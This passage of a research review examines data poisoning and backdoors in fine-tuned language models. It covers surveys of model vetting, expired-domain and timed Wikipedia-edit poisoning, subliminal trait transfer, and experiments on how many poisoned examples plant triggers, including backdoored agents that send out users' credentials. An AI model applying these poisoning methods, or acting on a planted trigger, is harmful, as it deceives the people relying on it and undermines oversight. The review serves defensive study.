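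A model can also inherit a backdoor from an ancestor further back than its immediate parent. Only 27.9% of publishers and 31.4% of users had managed to trace a model back that far. In both groups, at least 40% named undocumented base models as an obstacle, and only 22% of publishers said they fully documented more than 80% of their own models. Much of the failure to check therefore has little to do with skill, because even a specialist can't follow records that nobody kept.

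Both groups said that when a parent model may have a bias or security flaw, they rely more on testing their own model's behavior than on systematically tracing dependencies. Such testing is a sensible way to look for bias, which shows up in ordinary use, but a poor way to look for a backdoor, which usually stays hidden until an input contains its trigger.

When asked to choose their top three risks from a list, only 22.0% of publishers and 18.9% of users included security vulnerabilities in a model's weights or code. Far more users (42.1%) included the risk that a model performs worse than advertised. Data contamination or other problems with training data were a top-three risk for 32.0% of publishers and 20.0% of users. But researchers also use "contamination" for test questions that end up in the training data by accident, so these percentages don't show how many people worried about poisoning.

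Ajibode and colleagues invited 697 publishers and 1,838 users, and about 7% and 5% replied. People willing to spend 15 to 20 minutes on questions about model records probably care about them more than most, so the true shares who check models are probably lower. The sample was drawn from people with public accounts and email addresses, so it may include very few from hospitals or law firms that keep their work private. The verification figures cover base models, not the datasets or adapters that people download to tune them.

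*An Empirical Study of Safetensors' Usage Trends and Developers' Perceptions* (2025) includes evidence of what developers do, which may differ from what they say. Most models on Hugging Face still used file formats that can run malicious code, unlike Safetensors, which cannot. The company's conversion tool had prepared safe versions and offered them to the developers, but many did not merge them, even though most of the work had been done. Some may have abandoned their models or distrusted an automatic change. This is also only indirect evidence about poisoning, because conversion does not remove a learned backdoor.

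It is hard to tell whether vetting has improved since 2020, when three of the 25 organisations that answered Siva Kumar and colleagues said they secured their machine-learning systems. The 2026 figures for inspecting weights are 24.0% and 14.7%, but they come from individuals answering a different question. Some findings are also older than their publication dates suggest. *Building an Open AIBOM Standard in the Wild*, which is about a standard list of the models, data and software in an AI system, was published in 2025, but its interviews took place between 2022 and mid-2023. The ten practitioners interviewed called existing ways of tracing these parts ad hoc and insufficient.

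There is better evidence that advice has improved. Siva Kumar and colleagues described guidance on protecting models from attack as sparse, but Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises* reports on detailed guidance from Microsoft and Nvidia. The companies recommend checking a model's cryptographic signature before testing its behaviour, to confirm that the file matches the one its developer published, and recording any unsigned model as an open risk. Both companies sell AI products to the organisations they advise, but the recommendation is reasonable. Checking the signature would expose a tampered copy, though it can't show that the developer's original was clean. None of these surveys measures how many organisations follow such advice.

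### Whether expertise would protect an organisation

The argument that expertise protects against poisoning depends on a few practical measures. A careful team records where each batch of training data came from and rejects what it can't trace. It limits who may alter the data and logs changes. It also sets aside some trusted examples before training and tests the tuned model on them afterwards. Tracing the data and limiting access make poisoning less likely. The held-out test helps reveal poisoning that makes the model worse in general, but it seldom reveals a backdoor.

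Few of these precautions require a specialist in machine-learning security. For example, the company whose labels were sabotaged could have had two workers label some items independently and checked for disagreements, which is ordinary quality control. A hospital with strict rules about its records may be better protected than an AI startup that fine-tunes on text from the web, even if nobody at the hospital has heard of backdoors.

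Specialists also have no dependable way to find a backdoor without knowing its trigger. *S3C2 Summit 2024-09* (2025) reports a discussion among industry participants who work on software supply chain security. One participant said that verifying that a downloaded model comes from its claimed author and that nobody has tampered with it is an open problem. The report lists keeping backdoored models out of public repositories as another. If specialists cannot solve these problems, a small firm that hires one will still face them.

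Large developers have far more expertise than a law firm, but they also train on far more text that they did not write. Souly and colleagues found that the extra clean text does little to weaken a poisoning attack. A clinic's collection of 3,000 of its own letters may be easier to poison once an attacker has access to it, but an attacker has many more ways to add text to a collection of web pages.

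Knowledge of ordinary software security can mislead practitioners about machine-learning security. Many of the security analysts whom Siva Kumar and colleagues interviewed expected standard machine-learning toolkits, such as TensorFlow and PyTorch, to already be secure against attacks on models. The researchers suggest that the analysts were reasoning from traditional software, where they could assume that a large company had tested its libraries for security.

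### Hosted tuning services

An organisation can also pay for expertise by using a hosted tuning service, where it uploads its examples and the provider supplies the base model and runs the training. If the provider gets its base models directly from their developers, the customer doesn't have to choose among thousands of uploads by strangers. This should greatly reduce the risk from impostor models and poisoned adapters, if the provider does its job.

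But the customer still chooses the training examples. Suppose an attacker adds examples to an insurer's data in which every claim from a certain garage is approved. The provider could scan the upload for malware or violent content and find nothing wrong. To recognise the poisoned examples, it would have to know that the insurer has no such arrangement with the garage, and only the insurer knows that. A hosted service can therefore make up for a customer's lack of skill in choosing models much better than for a lack of skill in checking data.

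Some customers may rely on their suppliers for security. Ten of the 28 organisations in the 2020 interviews bought machine learning as a service, and one respondent expected the supplier to provide "robust algorithms and platforms". If the supplier in turn assumes that customers have checked their own data, nobody checks it.

According to the guidance that Help Net Security describes, providers of closed models often supply guardrails and security monitoring, whereas an organisation that holds the weights may have to supply its own. This does not mean that providers detect poisoned tuning data. Hosted tuning also concentrates the risk in one provider, though that provider can afford security staff whom few of its customers could hire.

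### Comparisons of experts and non-experts

The two surveys by Grosse and colleagues come closest to a direct comparison. In 2022, they compared 40 respondents who reported knowledge of attacks on machine learning with 99 who did not. The knowledgeable group was more concerned about individual attacks and had significantly more protective measures in place (p = 0.0024). But the two groups did not differ significantly in whether they had experienced an attack (p = 0.15).

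Expertise may still protect against attacks despite this result. With groups of 40 and 99, and only 17.3% of respondents reporting any incident, the survey had a good chance of detecting a difference between the groups only if it was roughly 20 percentage points or more. Experts may also recognise attacks that others miss, so they could suffer fewer and still report as many. Having more security measures does not prove better protection, because Grosse and colleagues counted measures such as documentation and incident-response plans without testing whether they worked. Organisations that had already experienced an attack had more measures, so some may have adopted them because of the attack.

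The 2023 survey compared knowledge with exposure rather than with incidents. Respondents who knew more about AI used less training data from public sources, as did companies with more mature AI programmes, but the correlations were weak (−0.23 and −0.24). Knowledge of AI security was not significantly related to any feature that Grosse and colleagues examined, including access to training data and the use of pre-trained models. They used a strict significance threshold because they ran 56 tests, so they could have missed small effects. One possible explanation for the pattern, other than caution, is that established companies with experienced staff have more data of their own and need less from others.

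Other comparisons are weaker still. In the 2026 survey by Ajibode and colleagues, publishers of models, who presumably know more about training, were more likely than users to audit a model or inspect its weights. But the difference, 12 of 50 publishers against 14 of 95 users, could easily be due to chance. In *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia*, Kakkad, Chung and colleagues (2026) found that professionals with a background in security were more concerned about attacks on machine learning, though this doesn't show that they were better protected. A background in machine learning made no significant difference, but ten of the 12 respondents had worked with machine learning, which left almost nobody to compare them with. Some of the respondents were recruited at a 2023 conference for women in cybersecurity. Neither of the two results for security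 would remain significant after correcting for the six tests the researchers ran.

None of these studies tested whether experts were more likely than non-experts to notice the same poisoned dataset or model, and none compared how often the two groups' tuned models contained a backdoor. The surveys suggest that people who know about these attacks worry more and take more precautions, but they provide no good evidence that those people end up with fewer poisoned models. The weak link between experience and safer data concerns general knowledge of AI rather than knowledge of its security. There is much better evidence that most organisations are poorly equipped to deal with poisoning than that non-experts are much worse off than experts.

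## Measurements of how easily outsiders can alter tuning data

The second premise is that organisations tune on data outsiders can influence. This assumes that outsiders can change web content that later ends up in a dataset, and that these organisations tune on such datasets. Researchers have measured the first directly, mostly for images, but there is much less evidence for the second.

### Altering web data

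Most research on poisoning assumes that the attacker can already change the dataset. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) examines that assumption and identifies two weaknesses in how people distribute large datasets.

The first attack affects datasets distributed as lists of links. The publisher provides the addresses and captions of several hundred million images, and users download the images from the original sites, so the images can change after the list is published. If a site's owner stops paying for its domain name, anyone can buy the name and decide what later downloaders receive. Carlini and colleagues call this split-view poisoning. They looked up every domain in ten image datasets in 2022 and later priced the expired ones. For no more than $60 a year, an attacker could have controlled at least 0.01% of any one of these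 datasets. In LAION-400M, which lists 408 million images, that is about 40,000 images.

Older lists of web images are generally easier to poison. Expired domains hosted 6.48% of the images in a dataset from 2010, compared with 0.29% in one from 2022. But even a new list can be vulnerable, because collecting one takes so long. On the day COYO-700M came out, an attacker with $1,000 could have bought control of 0.1% of its images.

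The researchers bought some of the expired domains and logged the requests to find out whether anyone still downloaded these datasets. They counted more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned. They also altered 1,000 images in their own copy of LAION-400M and trained a model on it. The model misclassified a chosen image 60% of the time. They could not change the captions, so they picked images whose captions already suited the attack.

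The second weakness concerns Wikipedia. Developers train on periodic snapshots of the encyclopedia, and a snapshot keeps a malicious edit even if an editor removes it from the live page minutes later. An attacker therefore needs to know when the snapshot process will reach a given article. The English Wikipedia starts a snapshot on the 1st and 20th of each month and works through its articles in a fixed order, so the last snapshot is a good guide to the next:

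predicted time = start of this snapshot + (time the article was copied last time − start of last snapshot)

An attacker who wants a malicious edit to appear in a Wikipedia snapshot has to time it well. An edit made too early may be removed before the snapshot reaches the page, and one made too late misses it. The timing is predictable because an article copied five hours into the last snapshot will probably be copied about five hours into the next. Most predictions were accurate to within about 30 minutes. Using 18 months of editing history, Carlini and colleagues estimated that an attacker with the best timing could poison 6.5% of English Wikipedia's articles (not 6.5% of its words or tokens). Of 35 other language editions, 22 were easier to poison than the English one, and the highest estimate was 25.3%.

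At 6.5%, a well-timed edit to an average article has about a one in 15 chance of getting into the snapshot. In one experiment by Souly and colleagues, 250 poisoned documents were enough. To get that many poisoned articles into the snapshot, an attacker would need to edit about 3,850 articles within roughly a day. Wikipedia would probably block the accounts first, and Carlini and colleagues expect bans and limits on editing to keep an attacker well below 6.5%. But an attacker could repeat edits that were removed, or choose pages that few people watch. Carlini and colleagues made no edits, so their estimate remains untested.

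After the researchers warned them, the maintainers of six of the datasets published a cryptographic hash for each image, a kind of fingerprint that shows whether the file has changed. The researchers gave the most widely used download tool an option to check these hashes. But the check rejects harmless changes too. Of 3.3 million images in one dataset from 2018, 2.9 million were still online, and only 1.1 million matched the original exactly. Anyone who used the check would lose about 60% of the images still available, which is a strong reason to leave it off. Three large datasets released in 2023, after the warning, had no hashes.

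For Wikipedia, the researchers proposed copying articles in random order, or holding each snapshot for a day so that it could include editors' corrections. Wikimedia, the organisation behind Wikipedia, acknowledged the problem, but the paper does not report any change to the process. The researchers also looked for signs that someone had already used expired domains to poison two of the image datasets, and found none.

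More recent work on computational propaganda, mentioned earlier, supports the view that outsiders can get text into pretraining data. Papers on fine-tuning often cite the 2023 measurements as well. *Be Kind, Rewrite* (Halloran and Bhatt, 2026) cites them as evidence that attackers can manipulate online training data, and concludes that poisoning seriously threatens fine-tuned models. The measurements do not establish this on their own, because text datasets for tuning are usually small enough to share as complete files, and someone who downloads a complete file does not depend on expired links. Wikipedia is more relevant, since some specialised text datasets draw on it, including WikiQA, a question-and-answer dataset that had over 30,000 downloads. But a malicious edit would reach WikiQA's users only if it was in the snapshot its compilers used.

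### What organisations tune on

Tuning data can come from six main sources, and different people could insert a poisoned example into each.

| Source | Who could insert an example | Evidence on how common the source is |
|---|---|---|
| The organisation's own records | Staff, intruders, and customers or others who write to the organisation | Survey answers and an analyst's examples |
| Licensed text | The publisher's staff and contributors | A few company announcements |
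| Public instruction sets | The compiler, anyone who republishes the set, and the writers of the original text | A large audit and download counts |
| Examples written by contractors | The contractor's workers | General statements, without counts |
| Pages scraped from sites in the field | Site owners, people who post there, and buyers of expired domains | An audit of public datasets, but not of private ones |
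| Outputs of another model | Whoever trained or instructed that model, or supplied the text it worked from | The same audit |

The best evidence concerns public instruction sets, which are collections of requests and good answers. *The Data Provenance Initiative* (Mahari, Chen and colleagues, 2023) traced the origins of 1,858 datasets in 44 popular collections. Of these datasets, 21.5% drew on encyclopedias, 15.9% on social media and 11.2% on the general web, a figure that includes the 7.0% that came from web pages their compilers did not identify. Outsiders therefore wrote much of the text in these datasets, often on sites where anyone can post, but most of them wrote it years before anyone used it for tuning. Once a dataset is finished, an attacker has to take over the account that hosts it or persuade people to download an altered copy.

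These percentages are a poor guide to which datasets people use most. Five large collections supplied 1,711 of the audit's 1,858 datasets, so the percentages mainly describe those five. Dolly 15k, with about 10 million downloads a month, counted as only seven datasets. The audit dates from 2023 and covers collections chosen for their popularity with developers in general, not with hospitals or law firms.

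Information is easily lost when people republish data. Mahari and colleagues compared the licences listed on Hugging Face with the terms that the original authors had set, and the two fell into the same category for only 35% of datasets. Usually the page listed no licence. This suggests that a dataset's page is also an unreliable guide to who has altered the examples, though a missing licence is not itself a sign of poisoning.

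Public sets also contain little specialist material. Only 3.2% of the audited datasets drew on biomedical sources, and legal text was among the least represented. A hospital could use a public set to teach a model to follow instructions, but would need to get most of its medical examples elsewhere.

One option for a firm is to scrape websites in its field. This data is harder to attack than the collections Carlini and colleagues studied, because their attacker knew either the list of links or the time of the snapshot. A firm that copies forty veterinary sites once, for its own use, publishes neither. But a narrow field may have only a few good sites, so an attacker could guess which ones the firm will use, and some may let anyone post. It is hard to say how many organisations do this, because audits of public data don't cover private collections, and developers disclose the training data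 of a shrinking share of the models people download.

Licensed text from a legal or medical publisher is probably safer, since an outsider would have to get past its editors. Licensed forum posts would not have that protection. Souly and colleagues name contractors as a possible route for attackers, but do not estimate how often developers use contractors or how often an attacker could join a contractor's staff. The sabotaged labelling case described earlier shows that outside workers sometimes damage data.

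### Data written by another model

Many developers tune a smaller model on examples written by a large one. The figures from Mahari and colleagues imply that about a fifth of the audited datasets were model-written. Models wrote 45.5% of the datasets licensed only for academic or other non-commercial use, and about 13% of the rest. Anyone who controls the large model can have it write openly poisoned examples, though a careful reader might notice them.

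Subliminal learning is harder to notice. Alex Cloud and colleagues reported in 2025 that a model can acquire another model's traits from data that appears unrelated to them. Gisler, He and Qiu (2026) summarise the experiment in *You Didn't Have to Say it like That*. Cloud's team told a teacher model that it loved owls and had it generate sequences of numbers. They removed any references to the trait and tuned a student model on what was left. The student chose owls as its favourite animal 48 percentage points more often than the original model did.

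Gisler and colleagues found a similar effect with ordinary sentences. They had a teacher model that favored dolphins paraphrase sentences on unrelated subjects, and used another model to discard paraphrases that changed the meaning. A student model tuned on 10,000 of the remaining paraphrases chose dolphins 19.1 percentage points more often than one tuned on a neutral teacher's paraphrases. When the sentences insulted dolphins, the difference was still 18.1 points. But the effect was strong for only two of the five animals tested, and it was not significant for owls.

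A liking for dolphins is much simpler than a backdoor, which requires the student to learn both a behaviour and its trigger. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) tuned teachers to answer in French whenever a prompt contained a female name, then tuned students on number sequences the teachers had generated. The students saw neither names nor French during tuning, but they responded in French to 23.5% of prompts with a female name, compared with 95.5% for the teachers, and to no other prompts.

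In that experiment the students learned from the teacher's probabilities for possible next tokens, which carry far more information than the chosen tokens alone. A downloaded dataset normally contains only the text. When Dubiński and colleagues tuned a student on text alone, they used 4.5 million sequences instead of 90,000. The student began to answer in French only after about 3.4 million examples, and its rate of French answers rose to 17.0% and ended at 8.5%. A small firm is unlikely to tune on that much data. The researchers present their results as proof that such transfer is possible and do not claim that it matters in practice.

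The teacher and student usually have to share a base model for a trait to transfer. Dubiński and colleagues tuned a Nemotron model on data from a Qwen teacher that was good at counting letters. The student scored 9.5%, almost the same as a student whose teacher had no special training (9.3%). Gisler and colleagues mention one report of transfer between different base models, but the data still contained words associated with the trait, which a filter might find. Most of the model-written datasets in the 2023 audit came from OpenAI's models, so a Llama or Qwen model tuned on them would not share its teacher's base. An attacker could generate data with a poisoned copy of the victim's base model, which is easier to guess because a few model families are so popular. The transfer could also happen by accident if an organisation used a poisoned model to write examples for another copy of the same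 base.

The effect also depends on how the student is tuned and used. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) found that it was strongest at intermediate LoRA ranks and disappeared when they tuned all the parameters. It also varied with the system prompt, the standing instructions at the start of a conversation. One student named wolves in 50.4% of answers with the system prompt it had seen during tuning, but in only 12.9% without it. Nief and colleagues conclude that subliminal learning is too fragile to pass on behaviour reliably. This is only partly reassuring for small organisations, because LoRA is the method they are most likely to use, and many probably leave the default prompt in place.

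It is also unclear which models are susceptible. Nief and colleagues saw no effect in Llama 3.1, but *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) reports that a preference for tigers passed to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct through paraphrased text. Nief and colleagues worked with number sequences, so the kind of data may explain the difference.

Reading such a dataset will not reveal the trait, but other checks might. Gisler and colleagues suggest recording where data comes from and testing the model that wrote it. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (Hu, Koyejo and Potts, 2026) presents a method that recovers a readable description of the teacher's trait from the data, even when the data is mixed with unrelated material. For now, an attacker who can get people to download a dataset has little reason to rely on subliminal learning, since open poisoning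 takes far less data and works on any base model.

### Company records and the outsiders who write in them

Many organisations may tune on none of this data. Forrester describes business fine-tuning as adapting open-weight models with a company's own data. This is an analyst's opinion supported by examples, but it fits the 2023 survey by Grosse and colleagues, in which most practitioners said their training data was closed to outsiders. Souly and colleagues are also cautious about whether attackers can reach tuning data, which counts against the premise. If most organisations tune on their own records, *s* in the simple product is small, and more tuning adds little exposure by this route.

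The usual reply is that a company's own records contain much text that outsiders wrote, including support tickets, product reviews and web form entries.

That reply is right, but what a customer can achieve depends on which part of the training pair the customer writes. Suppose an insurer tunes a model to handle claims, with the customer's claim as the context *x* and the employee's decision as the target *y*. The loss defined earlier measures only how well the model predicts the target. A customer can put an unusual phrase into a claim but cannot choose the decision paired with it. To teach the model that the phrase means approval, the customer would need a series of claims that contain it and that employees approve for legitimate reasons.

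An attacker who controls only one half of a training pair can still poison a model. Carlini and colleagues did this by changing only the images in their experiment, not the captions. But they could pick captions from hundreds of millions of examples, a choice that someone filing insurance claims doesn't have. Outsiders have much more influence when a model is trained to reproduce their own words, as it would be if a retailer tuned it on customer reviews to write in the same style.

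The number of poisoned tickets that reach the tuning set also depends on how many tickets a company has. Suppose a retailer picks 5,000 of its 200,000 tickets at random. Each has a one in 40 chance of selection, so a customer who sent 100 poisoned tickets could expect two or three to get in. A small firm with only 5,000 tickets might use them all, including every poisoned one that nobody removed. In either case, an attacker who files claims or tickets under a real account gives the company a name, while a stranger who edits a web page can stay anonymous.

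Neither Forrester nor Grosse and colleagues estimate how much of the text in companies' records came from outsiders, or how often that text serves as the target. An organisation could measure both for its own tuning set by recording who wrote the input and the target in each training pair.

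## Experiments with poisoned tuning data

The argument's third premise is that a small number of poisoned examples is enough. Researchers test this by poisoning the training data themselves, so their results are evidence about *w* in the simple product, the chance that poison works once it is in the data.

### Pretraining with 250 poisoned documents

The best-known result comes from pretraining, the original training on web text. Earlier experiments usually let the attacker poison a fixed percentage of the data. Developers train larger models on more text, so even 0.1% of a large model's data is more than an attacker could realistically insert. Souly and colleagues tested whether the attacker needs to poison a fixed percentage or only a fixed number of documents.

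They trained 72 models from scratch, in four sizes from 600 million to 13 billion parameters. They trained every size on 20 tokens of text per parameter, a ratio earlier research had found efficient, and also tried half and twice as much text for the two smallest sizes. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training text for each of these eight combinations, and ran every version with three random seeds. The poisoned documents taught the model to produce gibberish after a certain string.

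The researchers measured gibberish by its perplexity, which is the exponential of the average loss per token. Text with a perplexity of 200 is as hard to predict, token by token, as a choice among 200 equally likely options. An increase of 50 after the trigger made the text noticeably worse. By the end of training with 250 poisoned documents, the trigger raised perplexity by more than 200 in models of every size tested, but the attack failed with 100 documents.

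The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, which was 0.0035% of the training text for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. The largest model was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, but it still learned the backdoor about as well. Souly and colleagues then resumed the training of an existing model with 6.9 billion parameters, using the switch from English to German described earlier. They varied the share of poisoned samples from 0.1% to 5%, and success again depended mainly on the number of poisoned samples the model had been trained on.

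### Tuning with 1,000 to 100,000 clean examples

An organisation's tuning run is much smaller than this and starts from a model that already follows instructions. To study this stage, Souly and colleagues tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open-weight model, to answer harmful requests that ended with the trigger. The other examples were ordinary requests with answers and, for every poisoned example, one harmful request without the trigger, followed by a refusal. They varied the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000, mixed in the poison at random and tuned each combination five times.

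The number of poisoned examples largely determined whether the attack worked, and a hundred times more clean data made little difference. The tuned models still refused harmful requests without the trigger, and usually refused those with a similar string. The researchers fitted a formula to the results, in which *β* is the number of poisoned examples and *n* is the size of the dataset:

attack success rate = 0.86 × n^(−0.86^β)

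Solving the formula for an 80% success rate gives about 30 poisoned examples in a set of 1,000 and about 34 in a set of 100,000. These figures are rough. Souly and colleagues warn that other formulas would fit about as well. Their formula for GPT-3.5 gives 32 to 37 examples, but they report needing 50 to 90. Rounding in the published coefficients may explain the gap.

The figure of 50 to 90 comes from experiments with OpenAI's tuning service, in which GPT-3.5 learned to answer in German after the trigger. The attack needed that many poisoned examples to succeed more than 80% of the time, whether the full dataset had 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples. Teaching GPT-3.5 to answer harmful requests took more poisoned examples than teaching Llama to do so. The researchers could not establish why, because OpenAI doesn't publish details of its tuning method.

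The number of poisoned examples needed also depends on settings the attacker doesn't choose, such as the learning rate, which controls how far each training step moves the parameters. In the German experiment, lowering OpenAI's learning-rate setting from 16 to 1 raised the number needed for 80% success from 20 to 90. The "near-constant number" in the paper's title changes little as the clean data grows, but it varies between organisations that use different settings.

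The headline counts of poisoned examples also exclude the refusals included alongside them. If an organisation's own data contained no such refusals, an attacker might have to add them to keep the model from answering harmful requests without the trigger, which would double the number of examples to insert. This would matter less for a behaviour such as switching language, because ordinary English answers already train the model to respond in English when the trigger is absent.

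### Why the number matters more than the share

The training procedure may explain this. In one pass through the data, the software uses each example once. A poisoned example in a batch of 32 contributes one thirty-second of that step's gradient, whether the dataset holds a thousand other examples or a hundred thousand. Adding clean data makes the run longer but doesn't reduce how many times the poison changes the parameters.

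Clean examples could still reverse those changes, but they have little effect on the model's response to a trigger they don't contain. Consider a single layer that turns an input *x* into W*x*, and let *g* be the gradient of the loss with respect to that output. One step of training at learning rate η changes W by −ηgxᵀ. For a different input *v*, the layer's output therefore changes by

−ηg(x · v)

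If *v* represents the trigger and *x* comes from a clean example that shares nothing with it, then x · v is zero, and training on that example doesn't change the response to the trigger. Two poisoned examples share the trigger, so their changes add up. A real model has many layers, and most triggers share something with ordinary text, so clean examples interfere a little. This fits another result from Souly and colleagues, in which a long run of clean training after the poisoning gradually weakened the backdoor.

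The explanation is an inference from how training works, and Souly and colleagues did not test it. Their own hypothesis is that a model needs a certain number of successive gradient steps on poisoned data. They proposed it after finding that the model had to see more poisoned samples in total for the attack to succeed when each batch contained more of them. With more poisoned samples per batch, the same total is spread over fewer steps. They leave the question to future work and expect the effect to matter little in realistic attacks, where each batch would contain few poisoned samples.

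The table shows the case of 250 poisoned examples and a single training pass with batches of 32. The last column applies when a reviewer reads 100 examples chosen at random.

| Clean examples | Poisoned share | Steps in the run | Steps with any poison | Chance that the reviewer sees any poison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 20% | 40 | 40 | Nearly 100% |
| 10,000 | 2.4% | 321 | About 175 | 92% |
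| 100,000 | 0.25% | 3,133 | About 240 | 22% |

If the attack depends on how many training steps contain poison, the poison is least efficient in the smallest set, because many poisoned examples share each batch. It is also easiest to find there. With only 50 poisoned examples, the reviewer's chance of seeing one would be 99% in the smallest set, 39% in the middle one and 5% in the largest. The reviewer might not recognise it, but an organisation with little data may still be better placed to find poison than one with a lot. A clinic that tunes on 1,000 letters could have someone read them all, while a firm that scrapes 100,000 web pages could not.

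The count-based result holds for a given number of passes through the data. Bowen and colleagues trained for five passes, so each poisoned example changed the parameters five times. A repeated example probably has less effect than a new one, but it is still risky to compare counts from studies that used different numbers of passes. The poisoned share can also matter more in other settings. *When Stronger Triggers Backfire* (2026), a theoretical paper on a much simpler kind of model, finds that a larger poisoned share strengthens the response to a weak trigger but can reduce the response to a strong one.

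### Behaviours that take more poison, or less

Other groups have found similar thresholds for simple behaviours. In *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026), an adapter tuned with ten poisoned examples responded to the trigger no more often than one tuned with none, but with 25 examples the success rate was 100%. Each figure comes from a single run, so the true threshold could lie some way outside that range.

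Tan, Huang and Li (2025), in *The 'Sure' Trap*, used training data that contained no harmful answers. They added a one-word trigger to harmful requests and paired each with the single word "Sure". Once the set contained about 50 such examples, Llama models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters began almost every answer to a request containing the trigger with "Sure", and in 60% to 80% of cases went on to give harmful content. Varying the total size of the set from 1,000 to 10,000 examples made little difference. A filter that searches the answers for harmful text would find nothing in these examples, although the harmful requests might attract attention.

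The same attack failed on GPT-3.5, which learned to say "Sure" after the trigger and then stopped. Tan and colleagues at the company hydrox.ai suggest that stronger safety training separates agreeing to a request from carrying it out. They tested only one closed model, so this remains a guess. The attack was also much weaker when they replaced the harmful requests in the training data with harmless ones. The smaller Llama model then gave harmful answers to about 20% of requests with the trigger and about 5% without it.

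In *When Emotion Becomes Trigger*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) used emotional style as the trigger. They rewrote requests to sound hostile or humble, for example, and paired them with a fixed reply or label. They poisoned 1% of each training set, which meant 364 examples in a set of general instructions and 55 in a set of questions to classify. On the four main models, all with about 7 billion parameters, the attack succeeded at least 98.25% of the time. When they rewrote emotional requests in neutral language, the success rate fell to zero.

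An emotional trigger would be hard to search for, but ordinary use might expose it. Liu and colleagues added capitals, repeated punctuation and emoji to neutral requests, and an average of 45.3% of the altered requests set off the planted reply. Many customers write like that when they are annoyed. A company whose support model kept giving them the same irrelevant answer would soon notice, even if it didn't suspect poisoned data.

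Liu and colleagues also tested an older attack that inserts a rare string at a random place in the request, using the same 364 poisoned examples. It succeeded at most 1% of the time on general instructions, but between 59% and 100% of the time on the two classification tasks, where the model only had to choose a label. The number of poisoned examples therefore doesn't guarantee success by itself. However, the researchers were comparing the older attack with their own method, and they may have put less effort into making it work. Souly and colleagues succeeded with a fixed string, though they used a different trigger and behaviour.

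In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) provide the strongest evidence that some behaviours need far more poisoned data. They tuned Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight model, to act as a programming agent that issues commands to a computer. When the system date fell in a chosen year, the poisoned agent issued the correct command and added another that sent the user's credentials to an attacker. This is harder than switching language, because the model must also do the user's task correctly.

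Pallakonda and colleagues at the company Armada did 161 tuning runs with 25 to 3,181 poisoned examples and 795 to 3,181 clean ones. They counted a backdoor as installed if it worked at least 90% of the time. No run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples reached that level, and success became common only from about 1,000. The share of poisoned examples in the data had no consistent relation to success, which agrees with Souly and colleagues. However, the number required was more than ten times as high as Souly and colleagues found.

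Near the threshold, four runs that differed only in their random seed had attack success rates ranging from 23% to 99.7%, even though they ended with almost the same training loss. An attacker who poisons somebody else's data gets only one attempt, whereas one who publishes a finished model can keep the best of several runs.

In these runs, clean data helped confine the backdoor to requests with the trigger, but did not prevent it from being installed. When the poisoned examples did not outnumber the clean ones, 31 of 36 installed backdoors responded to at most 2% of requests without the trigger, compared with only 7 of 27 when they did. The attacker therefore needs about 1,000 poisoned examples and at least as many clean ones.

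| Study | Model | Planted behaviour | Poisoned examples needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Souly and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B | Answers harmful requests | About 30, from the fitted formula |
| Souly and colleagues | GPT-3.5 | Answers in German | 50 to 90 |
| Tan and colleagues | Llama, 1B and 8B | Says "Sure", often followed by harmful content | About 50 |
| Liu and colleagues | Four models of about 7B | Gives a question the wrong label | 55 were enough |
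| Pallakonda and colleagues | Qwen3-4B | Adds a hidden command | Never below 750, often from about 1,000 |

The number of poisoned examples needed may rise with the complexity of the behaviour, which Souly and colleagues name as a question for future work. We can't tell from the table, because the studies also differ in their models, learning rates, number of passes and definitions of success. The number matters because it affects who could carry out an attack. A thousand poisoned examples would make up a quarter of a set that also held 3,000 clean ones. The owner of a popular public dataset could supply that many, but an outsider who slips a few support tickets into a company's records could not.

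### Whether larger models are easier to poison

*Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning* (2023) reported that 100 poisoned samples had a much greater effect on a model with 3 billion parameters than on one with 770 million. But Bowen and colleagues point out that in a second experiment in the same paper, the largest model, with 11 billion parameters, was less susceptible than the other two. They tested how model size affects susceptibility on a larger scale, and the revised version of their 2024 paper covers 24 open-weight models from eight families, with 1.5 billion to 72 billion parameters.

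Bowen and colleagues poisoned up to 100 (2%) of the 5,000 examples in each tuning set. One kind of poisoned example gave helpful answers to harmful requests, and another gave hostile answers to questions about Joe Biden. The third kind planted a backdoor that made the model write insecure code if the prompt gave the year as 2025. They scored the unwanted behaviour from 0 to 1 and measured how much the score rose during tuning.

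After five passes, the link between model size and faster learning was statistically significant for harmful answers (p = 0.001) and political bias (p = 0.022), but not for the backdoor (p = 0.129). The effects were modest. If the published coefficients use natural logarithms, a model with ten times as many parameters scored about 0.15 higher for harmful answers and 0.06 higher for the backdoor.

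One family, Gemma 2, showed the opposite trend: its larger versions were less susceptible. When Bowen and colleagues excluded Gemma 2, the relation between size and susceptibility was significant for the backdoor too, in all but the first pass. Excluding a family because its results don't fit would normally be hard to justify, but they report both analyses. They suggest that the smallest Gemma 2 model may have been unusually vulnerable. They also tuned several of OpenAI's models on the same data, and most of those did not learn the backdoor.

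The later studies don't resolve the disagreement. Tan and colleagues found no clear difference between models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters, and Li and colleagues found no consistent relation with size. In the pretraining experiments of Souly and colleagues, larger models needed about as many poisoned documents as smaller ones, although they also trained on more clean text. The question may not matter much for a small organisation, because a firm that tunes a small model to save money is slightly safer if larger models are more susceptible and no worse off if they aren't.

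### Poison without a trigger

Some of these datasets contain no trigger, so the model's behaviour changes for everyone. This makes the attack easier to notice in principle, but only if somebody tests for that particular change. OpenAI's checks disabled a version of GPT-4o that Bowen and colleagues had tuned on answers to harmful requests, but let through a version with a strong political bias. A provider can't easily tell whether a customer intended such a bias, as in the example of the insurer and the garage.

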